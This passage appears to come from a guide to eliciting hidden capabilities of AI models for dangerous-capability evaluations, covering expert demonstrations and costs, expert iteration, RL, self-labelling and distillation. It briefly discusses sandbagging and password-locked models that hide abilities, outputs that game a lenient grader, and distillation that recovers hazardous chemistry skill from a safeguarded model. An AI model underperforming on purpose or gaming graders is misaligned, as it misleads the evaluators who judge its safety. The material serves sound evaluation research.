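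Evaluators should also search for a demonstration's text online, because they may be paying expert rates for a document that the model saw in pretraining. For test items, the concern is that the model may have memorised the answer. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets. They matched identifiers as well as the meaning of the prompts and code, had a language model review the closest pairs, and found no duplicates.

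The last step is to keep training items separate from test items, as METR's guidelines require. Splitting the questions at random is not enough. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has three questions for each protocol, so a model trained on one could be tested on a protocol it had already seen. All the questions about one protocol should therefore go in the same set, and so should protocols that one author adapted from a common original. The simplest way to do this is to assign each author to the training or test set before they start writing.

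### What it costs

Suppose an evaluator commissions 200 demonstrations, each taking 5 hours to write and 1.5 hours to review, and pays both writers and reviewers $150 an hour. The work takes 1,300 hours and costs $195,000. If reviewers reject a quarter of the demonstrations, the remaining 150 cost $1,300 each.

OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers $150 an hour. METR advertised a base rate of $100 an hour plus a bonus of $50 for each hour that the task takes on average, so an engineer who succeeds in the average time would also earn $150 an hour. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* puts Mercor's average at about $105 an hour and reports that Alignerr, another supplier, pays up to $200 to people with advanced qualifications in chemistry. Rare specialists may cost more or be unavailable. Mercor's chief executive said in Dagens PS's *Så mycket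 tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that demand from AI labs was three to four times what the company could supply.

The other assumptions are rougher. GDPval tasks take an expert 7 hours on average, so 5 hours of writing is reasonable for a task of moderate length. An hour and a half of review is enough for one careful reading, whereas each GDPval task received five human reviews on average. A rejection rate of one quarter is close to that of *JobBench* (2026), where 71% of tasks passed three stages of checking, but TroubleshootingBench lost about half of its protocols.

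The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Total cost | Demonstrations kept | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $195,000 | 150 | $1,300 |
| Rate of $105 an hour | $136,500 | 150 | $910 |
| Rate of $200 an hour | $260,000 | 150 | $1,733 |
| Half rejected | $195,000 | 100 | $1,950 |
| Bad quarter stopped at the draft stage, after 1 hour of writing and half an hour of review | $157,500 | 150 | $1,050 |
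| Another expert repeats a fifth of the accepted tasks, at 5 hours each | $217,500 | 150 | $1,450 |
| Week-long tasks, with 40 hours of writing and 12 of review | $1,560,000 | 150 | $10,400 |

These figures leave out recruitment, suppliers' fees, software and the evaluator's own staff. The estimate for week-long tasks is probably also too low, because people fail more often at long tasks. On METR's longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If reviewers rejected half of the week-long demonstrations, each accepted one would cost $15,600.

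Payment terms affect what experts produce. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that this encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. They kept 286 successful runs from about 460 attempts, after removing failures, tasks outside their sample, and runs with problems such as forbidden AI tools. Speed bonuses suit a study of how fast people work, but demonstrations should be complete, which an hourly rate with a bonus for passing review would encourage.

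Some evaluations need fewer than 150 demonstrations. In the experiments on password-locked models, a handful was often enough to bring out an ability the model already had. A pilot of ten would cost $9,750 on the original assumptions. It would give a first estimate of writing time and rejection rate, and enough examples for a trial round of fine-tuning. A larger order makes sense when the subject has many parts, since 150 well-chosen examples can cover fifty kinds of error three times each.

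### How expert data goes wrong

#### Missing steps

Experts leave out steps that seem obvious to them. A biologist may write "the working solution is ten times too concentrated" without the calculation, because they saw it at a glance. The model then learns to state a conclusion at that point without working it out, and on a new protocol it states a wrong one. During training, the loss stays high at the same place in example after example, because the preceding text doesn't make the conclusion predictable. A reviewer can find the gap earlier by following only the written steps. This works best with someone from a neighbouring field. METR's contractors, for example, struggled with tools and methods that the maintainers took for granted, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" about a program the repository used.

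#### An unfamiliar style

An expert's way of working may also be difficult for the target model to imitate. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) contains an extreme case, although the "expert" was a larger language model, not a person. The researchers added a few expert trajectories to the RL training of a model that answered questions by searching for several facts in turn. In one version of the method, each trajectory's weight depended on the probability the model assigned to the whole trajectory. Early in training that probability was almost zero, and the trained model answered no questions correctly. A version that gave the trajectories a constant weight worked.

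SFT does not weight examples in this way, but unfamiliar trajectories can still waste training on style. High loss throughout a demonstration, including on steps the model can already do, suggests this problem. The evaluator can ask experts to correct the model's own attempts rather than write new demonstrations, which keeps most of the text in a form the model already produces. Corrections take less time, but they may preserve a poor approach that an expert would not have chosen.

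#### Experts weaker than the model

Training a model on answers worse than its own can leave it below its best performance, as the password-locked experiments showed. This is now a practical concern in some subjects, where models can match or outperform experts. In 2025, OpenAI tested models on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and every model beat the 80th-percentile PhD holder, who scored 63%. In GDPval, specialists judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than the human expert's. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer one in half an hour.

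Experts still outperform models on some tasks. Every model that OpenAI tested on TroubleshootingBench scored below the 80th-percentile human. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the best of the 2026 models tested averaged 67.3%, while each task author's reference solution scores 100%. That gap is partly by design, because the task authors also wrote the graders and the final tasks were selected because models found them hard.

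Before placing a large order, the evaluator can check whether the experts are good enough by giving the same ten tasks to the model and several candidates, then having someone grade the answers blind. Combining experts' answers can also help. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge questions, the answer most experts chose was right 80% of the time, better than any of the models. Long written solutions are harder to combine, but several experts can at least agree on the conclusion before one of them writes it up.

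#### Facts the model lacks

A correct demonstration can do harm if it depends on a fact that the model never learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) varied the proportion of fine-tuning examples that introduced new facts and tested the model on questions it had to answer from memory. The model learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate, or state false information as fact, rose linearly. One explanation is that such examples train the model to produce facts with no basis in its existing knowledge. In an elicitation experiment, this training could cause under-elicitation by making the model worse at questions it previously answered correctly.

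Later papers support the result. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which training only on facts the model could probably already answer gave higher test accuracy and less overfitting than training on all the data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. It also points out that earlier studies mostly tested recall from memory and mixed different types of knowledge in training. The size of the effect is therefore less certain on long tasks where the model can look things up.

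The same paper reviews a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in their training data. This suggests that well-chosen demonstrations could limit the damage. A model trained on demonstrations of a biologist stating an obscure concentration from memory may learn to state some concentration whenever it needs one. It may learn to look the concentration up instead if the demonstrations show the biologist checking the data sheet, which is another reason to record tool calls.

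Before training, the evaluator can list the facts each demonstration relies on and ask the model for each one several times. If the model consistently fails to recall a fact, the evaluator can add it to the prompt or to a document the model can open, or leave the demonstration out. If the threat model allows training to add new knowledge, the demonstration can stay, but the evaluator should retest the model on questions it answered correctly before training.

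Evaluators can copy TroubleshootingBench only in part, because demonstrations should not teach the model new facts. Its unpublished protocols make good test items because the model is unlikely to have memorised them. If used as demonstrations, they would teach tacit knowledge that the model may never have had, and a higher score afterwards could reflect this new knowledge rather than a latent ability. When the aim is to reveal what the model already knows, experts should write new solutions to problems whose underlying facts are in textbooks and published papers.

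## Generating synthetic and self-produced training data

When each accepted demonstration costs $1,300 or more, evaluators have good reason to generate some of the training data with programs and models. They can build tasks around an answer they already know, train the target model on its own successful attempts, or train it on easier or harmless tasks and hope that the improvement carries over. These methods reduce the need for experts, but experts still have to judge whether an altered protocol would fail, whether the grader accepts the right answers, and whether a harmless task needs the same skills as the hazardous one.

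### Inserting a known error

Putting an error into a protocol is much easier than finding one. For example, a program can take a working protein assay protocol, change a 1-in-100 dilution to 1-in-10, and record the step, the old value and the new one as the answer key. Experts inserted the errors in TroubleshootingBench by hand, but a program can turn one protocol with 20 quantities into dozens of tasks in a moment.

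Most of the effort goes into making sure the answer key is right. The original protocol should be one that somebody has run successfully, because an untested one may contain a second error that nobody recorded. The change also has to affect the result. Extending a ten-minute incubation to twelve minutes may have no effect, in which case a model would be right to ignore it. A biologist can review a sample of the altered protocols and discard the kinds of change that make no difference.

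The altered text should not contain clues that reveal the error. If step 3 is changed to a 1-in-10 dilution but step 7 still mentions "the 1-in-100 dilution", the model can find the error by comparing the two steps, without using any biology. The set should also include unaltered protocols, because a model trained only on altered ones will learn to report an error every time.

An answer key is enough for grading, but a demonstration also needs the reasoning. For numerical errors, a program can fill in a template with the calculation. For other errors, the evaluator can show the target model the answer, ask it to write out the checks that lead there, and then train it on those checks without the answer in the prompt. The model may write a plausible justification for a conclusion it could not have reached unaided. A reviewer can test for this by hiding the final answer and seeing whether the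 written steps lead to it.

Inserted errors also tend to be simpler than natural ones. Programs change numbers because that is easy, whereas real experiments often fail because someone omitted a detail or combined two choices that are harmless separately. A model trained on thousands of altered numbers may learn to notice odd numbers but few other errors. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking experts which errors they see in practice and inserting those, and by keeping some natural errors for the test.

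### Training the model on its own successes

If a grader can recognise a correct answer, the target model can produce its own demonstrations through expert iteration:

1. The model makes many attempts at each training task.
2. The grader scores the attempts, and the evaluator discards the failures.
3. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on the successes.
4. The new version of the model attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats until the score on a separate set of tasks stops rising.

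Whether this works depends mainly on how often the model succeeds at the start. Suppose the evaluator has 200 faulty protocols and samples 64 attempts at each, or 12,800 in total. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the evaluator can expect 64 successes. The chance of at least one success on a given protocol is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁶⁴ ≈ 27%

so about 55 of the 200 protocols will contribute something to the training set. The table below repeats the calculation for other success rates.

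| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes | Chance of at least one on a given task | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 6% | 12 |
| 0.5% | 64 | 27% | 55 |
| 5% | 640 | 96% | 192 |

At a 0.01% success rate, the evaluator has almost nothing to train on and a 28% chance of finding no successes. At 0.5%, the first round yields 64 successes, which is a small but usable set. If training on them raised the rate to 5%, the second round would produce ten times as many, from nearly every protocol.

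The calculation assumes all the protocols are equally hard. If the model succeeded 5% of the time on 20 easy protocols and never on the other 180, the evaluator would still expect 64 successes, but from only about 19 protocols. It is therefore worth counting solved tasks as well as successful attempts.

#### What a few seed demonstrations change

Demonstrations are most valuable when the success rate is close to zero. If ten expert demonstrations raise the rate from 0.01% to 0.5%, the same 12,800 attempts yield 64 successes instead of one. Without the demonstrations, getting 64 successes would take about 640,000 attempts, and the grader would have to score them all. The seed demonstrations can be mediocre, as they were in the password-locked experiments, because they only have to get the model to succeed sometimes.

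Rare successes are more likely to be a problem on long tasks. A model that completes each of five steps 20% of the time will complete all five about 0.03% of the time. The evaluator can give the model a partly finished attempt and ask it to continue. Starting from the fifth step, the model would succeed 20% of the time, and the evaluator could then move the starting point back one step at a time. The evaluator can also grade each step separately, so that a good beginning counts even when the attempt fails later.

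#### Expert iteration and RL on the same grader

RL uses the same attempts and grader as expert iteration, so its advantage over expert iteration is smaller than comparisons with ordinary SFT suggest. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should compare RL with SFT on grader-selected samples, because SFT on weak human demonstrations lacks the information that the grader provides. It is a position paper without experiments, but its mathematics shows why the starting success rate matters for RL too.

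RL training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength set by a number β. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect answer earns 0, the best possible result of training is

log(odds of success after) = log(odds of success before) + 1/β

With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148. A model that starts at 0.5% would reach 43%, while one that starts at 0.01% would reach only 1.5%. A smaller β allows a larger change, but the formula assumes perfect optimisation. A real training run can only reinforce successes it samples, and at 0.01% the whole batch might contain only one.

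Common forms of RL make failed attempts less probable, while expert iteration discards them. RL also updates the model continuously, whereas each round of expert iteration produces a fixed set of accepted attempts. An evaluator can read these and remove bad ones before training, so expert iteration is safer when the grader is new or unreliable.

Under Li and Liu's test, training revealed an ability rather than created it if the original model could already succeed given enough attempts. The evaluator should therefore record the original model's success rate before the first round of training.

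### How filtered attempts go wrong

#### The grader accepts the wrong thing

If the grader checks whether the answer mentions the faulty step, an answer that lists every step as suspicious will pass. Once a few such attempts enter the training set, the model produces more of them, and after several rounds it may produce little else while its training score rises. The evaluator can close this loophole by accepting only answers that name a single step. Reading a random sample of accepted attempts each round, and occasionally scoring the model with a second grader not used in training, can also help catch other loopholes.

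Even accidental grading errors do more damage when successes are rare. A grader that accepts one in every 500 wrong answers would let through about 25 wrong answers in 12,800 attempts. These would make up 28% of the training set if the true success rate were 0.5%, and about 95% if it were 0.01%.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also name the correct step by luck. If each protocol has 12 steps and the model guesses every time, it will be right about 1,070 times in 12,800 attempts, compared with 64 successes in the earlier example. Training on these correct guesses would teach it to guess confidently. Asking for the corrected concentration as well as the step removes most lucky guesses.

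When the answer is harder to determine, the grader can check the steps that led to it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) needed reliable labels for solutions to school mathematics problems, so they judged the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each solution's steps with a reference solution. An evaluator could check accepted attempts the same way, though a model grader makes errors of its own.

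#### Too little variety

Easy tasks produce the most successes, so they soon dominate the training set. The model then becomes more reliable at what it could already do, but its answers grow more alike with each round, so it is less likely to find a different approach to the tasks it still fails. Keeping at most three or four successes per task limits the imbalance, as does making more of the next round's attempts on unsolved tasks.

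#### A model that does not try

Expert iteration can only select from what the model produces. If the model is sandbagging, its successes will be rare and its results will look like those of a model that lacks the ability. The RL-resistant models that Jang and colleagues created are an example. A habit of giving up early or answering too briefly can have the same effect.

A low yield is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. Before concluding that it can't, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on one or two correct demonstrations, as in the earlier test for a latent ability, and sample again.

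### Labels without a grader

Sometimes nobody can build a reliable grader. Two experienced biologists may disagree about which of two experimental plans is better, and no program can settle the matter. Wen and colleagues developed internal coherence maximisation (ICM) for such cases. It trains a model on labels that the model itself assigned, without any externally provided correct answers.

The method searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each set receives a score:

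score = α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

The first term adds up, over all the examples, the log probability the model assigns to each label given all the other labels. The second term counts simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, a set in which every label is "true" would score well. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

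The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't settle too soon on a poor set of labels.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 2,048 to 2,560 such labels for each of three standard tasks. They added a fourth task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, to test whether the method could bring out an ability that human labels would miss. Models are much better at this task than people. The table shows accuracy after training on labels from each source.

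| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Did a man or a woman write this post? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The reference labels were correct answers except in the third row, where they came from individual human annotators. People scored about 60% on the blog posts, so a model trained to imitate them would probably have fallen well short of its ability. The model's own labels also worked better than reference labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because the model's labels agree with its understanding of the task.

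They also used the method on a much larger scale, having a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it as the grader for RL. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code.

The main limitation of ICM for elicitation is that it produces judgements, not worked answers. It could supply a grader for expert iteration, but it would not show a model how to run a week-long task. It also works only for concepts that are already salient in the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on a hidden preference for poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the method's success, namely that coherence with what a model learned in pretraining protects it from overfitting.

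The conditions in these tests were also favourable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added distractions to similar tasks. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers tested prompts and simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, not fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may differ for fine-tuning. But they point out that people use any such method when they have no correct answers, so they may not notice when it has picked up the wrong concept.

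If the badly written protocols in a set are also the faulty ones, the model may label protocols by how professional they would look to a biologist rather than by whether they are correct. Adding a few dozen protocols with known, inserted errors would reveal the problem.

### Training on easier or harmless tasks

Evaluators can also train on tasks for which good data are plentiful. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave this approach its best-known support. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

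share recovered = (score after easy data − untrained score) / (score after hard data − untrained score)

If a model's score on hard test questions is 50% before training, 58% after training on easy data and 60% after training on hard data, the easy data have recovered 80% of the benefit of the hard data.

Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on four sets of questions, from primary school science to university science and mathematics. Easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave over an unsupervised baseline. The main results came from putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four sets. The exception was school mathematics, where easy examples helped less with the longest problems.

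Easy data could be the better purchase. When hard examples cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones produced higher scores on the hard questions more often than not. Training on easy examples also worked better when at least 10% of them had wrong labels and the error rate for hard examples was twice as high. Such labeling errors are a realistic concern in specialist subjects.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On university science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74%, and training on third-grade ones recovered 57%.

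A later paper, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), found a steeper decline. It estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models rather than from school years or expert ratings. The researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten levels, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones. Sometimes a model scored lower than before training.

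Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to difficulty for models. A set of questions that people call easy therefore probably contains some that are hard for models, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues saw so much transfer. Differences in the studies' models and training methods may also help explain their different results. For elicitation, it is safer to rank tasks by the target model's own success rate, which expert iteration already provides, and to include a range of difficulty levels.

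The training method also affects transfer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on problems with small graphs improved performance on larger graphs under every method except plain SFT, and that an RL method did best. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that when a teacher model supervised the target model's own attempts at mathematics problems, training on very easy problems and training on very hard ones led to final scores less than two points apart. A mixture of difficulties generally did better.

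#### From easy tasks to proxy tasks

The evidence on difficulty is an imperfect guide for proxy tasks, because a proxy may be just as difficult as the hazardous task but differ in subject. The graph experiments give reason for caution, since models were worse at applying a procedure to a different representation of the same problem than to a larger problem in a familiar form.

Canavan and colleagues showed transfer across subjects, though with a classifier rather than a fine-tuned model. They trained it on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 8B model, the figure was 67%. Transfer from a remote proxy may thus depend heavily on the model being tested.

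Evaluators can check how well training transfers between two harmless subjects before relying on transfer to a hazardous one. For example, they could train the model to find errors in protein assays and test it on protocols for testing water quality. They would then train a second copy on water-quality protocols and calculate what share of its improvement the first copy achieved, using the same formula as Hase and colleagues. If the protein assays recover 80% of the benefit, they may also be a reasonable proxy for a more sensitive subject that draws on similar skills. If they recover 20%, a low score on the hazardous test would be weak evidence about the model's ability. This check is only a guide, since the hazardous subject may require knowledge that neither harmless one does.

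### Generated trajectories compared with human ones

The closest comparison between generated and human data comes from agents that operate ordinary software. In *Learn from Weaknesses*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on spreadsheet, presentation, media-player and code-editor tasks. They trained some versions on AgentNet, a large collection of human-validated trajectories, and others on automatically generated trajectories, capped at 22 to 52 per program.

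The LearnWeak method has the target model and a stronger model attempt the same tasks. It keeps the tasks that only the stronger model completes, summarises the target model's errors, and generates new tasks that exercise the same weaknesses. The stronger model's trajectories then serve as examples for the target model, so the method also involves distillation.

| Training data and method | Average success rate |
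|---|---|
| No further training | 40.7% |
| All relevant human-validated trajectories | 47.9% |
| Human-validated trajectories, matched budget | 46.5% |
| Three other automatic generators, matched budget | 45.1–46.9% |
| LearnWeak's trajectories with ordinary SFT | 45.5% |
| LearnWeak's trajectories with its own training method | 55.2% |

Most of LearnWeak's large lead over the human data came from its training method, which compares the two models' actions step by step and corrects only the part that differs. With ordinary SFT, training on its trajectories worked about as well as training on the human ones. That is still useful to an evaluator, because people spent less than two hours per program preparing the starting tasks.

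More generated data did not always help. One technique generated eight alternative actions for each step of ten trajectories. The trained model averaged 36.2%, worse than with no training, which suggests that many variations on a few examples are a poor substitute for different tasks. LearnWeak's scores on the spreadsheet and code-editor tasks also peaked after an intermediate number of rounds, then fell with further rounds.

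Training data generated for one model may not suit another. Kim and colleagues trained a model on spreadsheet tasks, and its score rose from 28.1% to 41.1% when the tasks were built around its own weaknesses but fell to as low as 22.7% when they were built around another model's. On the code editor, it made little difference whose weaknesses the tasks targeted. An evaluator reusing a training set should at least check it against the new model's failures.

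*Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned written accounts of solved capture-the-flag exercises into simulated trajectories for training security agents, without running the exercises. It reports that models trained on these trajectories reached state-of-the-art results and closed the gap between open and proprietary models. The method avoids the need for working practice environments, which are in short supply, but nobody can check a simulated command by running it. Evaluators would also need to remove accounts of any exercise that appears in their test.

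The project's researchers also found and repaired faulty exercises, which made up 6% of the existing benchmarks they examined. In expert iteration, a broken exercise uses up its 64 attempts without producing a solution to train on. In a test, the model's failure on it can be mistaken for a lack of ability. Before training or testing on a generated set, an evaluator should have a person or a program solve each task at least once.

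## Distilling demonstrations from another model

In distillation, a teacher model writes the demonstrations and the evaluator trains the target model on them. LearnWeak took its trajectories from a stronger model, and GPT-4 wrote solutions for several of the password-locked experiments. The main attraction is cost. If a provider charges $25 per million tokens, a thousand 4,000-token solutions cost $100 in total, less than a tenth of the price of one accepted demonstration from an expert. However, a higher score after training may reflect abilities the target learned from the teacher rather than abilities it already had.

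### The procedure

For the faulty protein assays, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a teacher that scores well above the target on a small development set, and whose provider permits this use of its outputs.
2. Sample several solutions to each training protocol, with the full working.
3. Grade the solutions and discard any that name the wrong step or give the wrong corrected concentration.
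4. If the teacher's style is very different from the target's, have the target reword the accepted solutions, then grade them again in case it dropped a step.
5. Fine-tune the target on the remaining solutions and test it on protocols from outside the training set.

A strong teacher removes the problem of rare successes. In the earlier example, a target model that succeeded in 0.5% of attempts needed 12,800 attempts to solve about 55 of 200 protocols. If all the protocols were equally hard, a teacher that succeeds in 60% of attempts would solve about 195 of them in 800 attempts, four per protocol. In practice, protocols vary in difficulty, and the target probably most needs demonstrations of the ones the teacher fails. An expert's time is better spent on those than on the ones the teacher solves.

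The threat model limits the choice of teacher. Public and open-weight models are usually fair choices, but a stronger model that the developer has not released would give the target model help that no outsider could get.

### Why familiar text is easier to learn from

Researchers call text on-policy if the target model generated it, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. Training on off-policy text can waste effort on learning style, just as training on an expert's solutions can waste effort on learning an unfamiliar way of working. Suppose a solution is 400 tokens long and the target model assigns each token a probability of 0.9, for a total loss of about 61 bits. If another model wrote the same reasoning in a style to which the target assigns only 0.5 per token, the loss would be 400 bits. Most of the extra loss comes from phrasing and layout, but training still reduces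 it.

Off-policy demonstrations also leave out the situations that the target model's own mistakes create. A strong teacher rarely misreads a unit, so its solutions rarely show how to recover from that error. If the target misreads a unit in step 2 of a test protocol, it has probably seen no demonstration of what to do next. A long task gives it many chances to make such mistakes.

The password-locked experiments offer some evidence. The strong model's critiques worked better than the reference critiques, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that samples of the hidden behaviour brought the locked model very close to its ceiling on the other tasks too. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of on-policy data, because the locked model had already learned to produce such samples when given the password.

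On-policy distillation combines a teacher with text the target writes itself. The target writes an attempt and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, so training corrects the target where the teacher would have continued differently. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this with RL, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on teachers' outputs. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with RL and to 74.4% with on-policy distillation, which took about a tenth of the GPU time that RL did. The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which in practice usually means a teacher with open weights.

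### How distillation imports capability

SFT works the same way whether a demonstration uses a method the target already has or one that is new to it. A teacher's solution might use a conversion factor that the target never learned, or check the quantities in an order that the target never uses. After enough examples, the target does the same. Li and Liu argue that SFT is more than imitation because good enough demonstrations can transmit behaviour that the target would not have produced on its own.

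Their analysis compares how probable an answer is in the demonstrations with how probable it was under the original model:

log [ p_demo(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the task, y is the answer, and p₀ is the original model's probability. Suppose half of the demonstrations use a certain method. If the original model used it in one attempt out of 200, the ratio inside the brackets is 100, and training has made a rare behaviour common. If the model would have used it once in a billion attempts, the ratio is 500 million, and it makes little sense to say that the model already had the method. As p₀ approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and Li and Liu treat this as the boundary between eliciting a capability and creating one. In practice, the boundary depends on how many attempts the evaluator considers reasonable.

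#### The share of the gap recovered

The following formula measures how far distillation has moved the target towards its teacher:

share recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (teacher score − original score)

Suppose the target finds the error in 20% of test protocols before training and 50% after, and the teacher finds it in 70%. Training then recovers (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 60% of the initial gap between the target and the teacher.

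This figure does not measure how much of the gain came from the teacher. The target might also have reached 50% by training on its own successful attempts, in which case the teacher only saved time. If those attempts would have taken it only to 25%, most of the gain probably came from the teacher. The share is 60% in both cases, so the evaluator needs control experiments to tell them apart. The share is also unstable when the teacher is only slightly better than the target. With a teacher at 24%, an error of two points in the fine-tuned score would change the share by 50 percentage points.

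The formula adapts a measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which studied the opposite situation, where a weak teacher trains a stronger model. The original measure defines the gap as the difference between the weak teacher's score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Later work on weak teachers, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), keeps that version, so its results are not comparable with those from experiments with stronger teachers, even when both are called "performance gap recovered". *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) used the version for stronger teachers and found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on the teacher's outputs recovered about 40% of the gap on hazardous chemistry tasks.

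### Capability or style

Early results suggested that distillation copied little except style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated many of the models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge and coding, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data was very similar to the test questions. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

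The DeepSeek-R1 paper, published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, reported very different results. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy with SFT alone on about 800,000 samples, most of which were filtered reasoning solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

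| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B after distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The tests check whether the answer is correct, so style cannot explain these scores. The scores do not prove that distillation beats RL in general, since the teacher got its ability from a much larger RL run. But an evaluator who had used only RL on the Qwen model would have badly underestimated what someone with access to DeepSeek-R1 could get the Qwen model to do.

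Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, examined more directly whether such gains are imported. They gave models many attempts at each problem. As the number of attempts grew, the RL-trained models lost their advantage over their base models, which suggests that RL had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. A distilled model kept its advantage, so by Li and Liu's criterion it had gained something its base model could not reach.

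Several differences probably account for the contrast with 2023. Gudibande and colleagues trained smaller and weaker models, mostly on ordinary chat answers, while DeepSeek's samples contained long worked solutions that showed how to reach the answer. Even in the 2023 experiments, imitation improved accuracy when the data targeted one kind of question, as elicitation data usually do. Transfer is still not guaranteed, and OpenAI's distillation run on gpt-oss brought no gain.

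### When no stronger teacher exists

The most capable models may have no stronger teacher to learn from. The evaluator can then use a weaker model instead, often the target's predecessor. Burns and colleagues studied whether this can work, although they were interested in how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. The paper then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, errors included, and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers. The models were from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The large model trained on the small model's labels nearly always outperformed the small model. It closed part of the gap between the small model and the copy trained on correct answers,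 but the share it closed varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | An added training term that favours confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; up to 40% or more when the teacher was close | Training a series of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before |
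| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Unsupervised fine-tuning beforehand |

None of the methods helped on every task, but the added term made the largest difference. It rewards the strong model for being confident in its own prediction, even when the teacher's label differs. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But those tasks were all two-way choices, and it is not obvious how to apply the term to a worked solution with dozens of steps.

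#### How much the student copies

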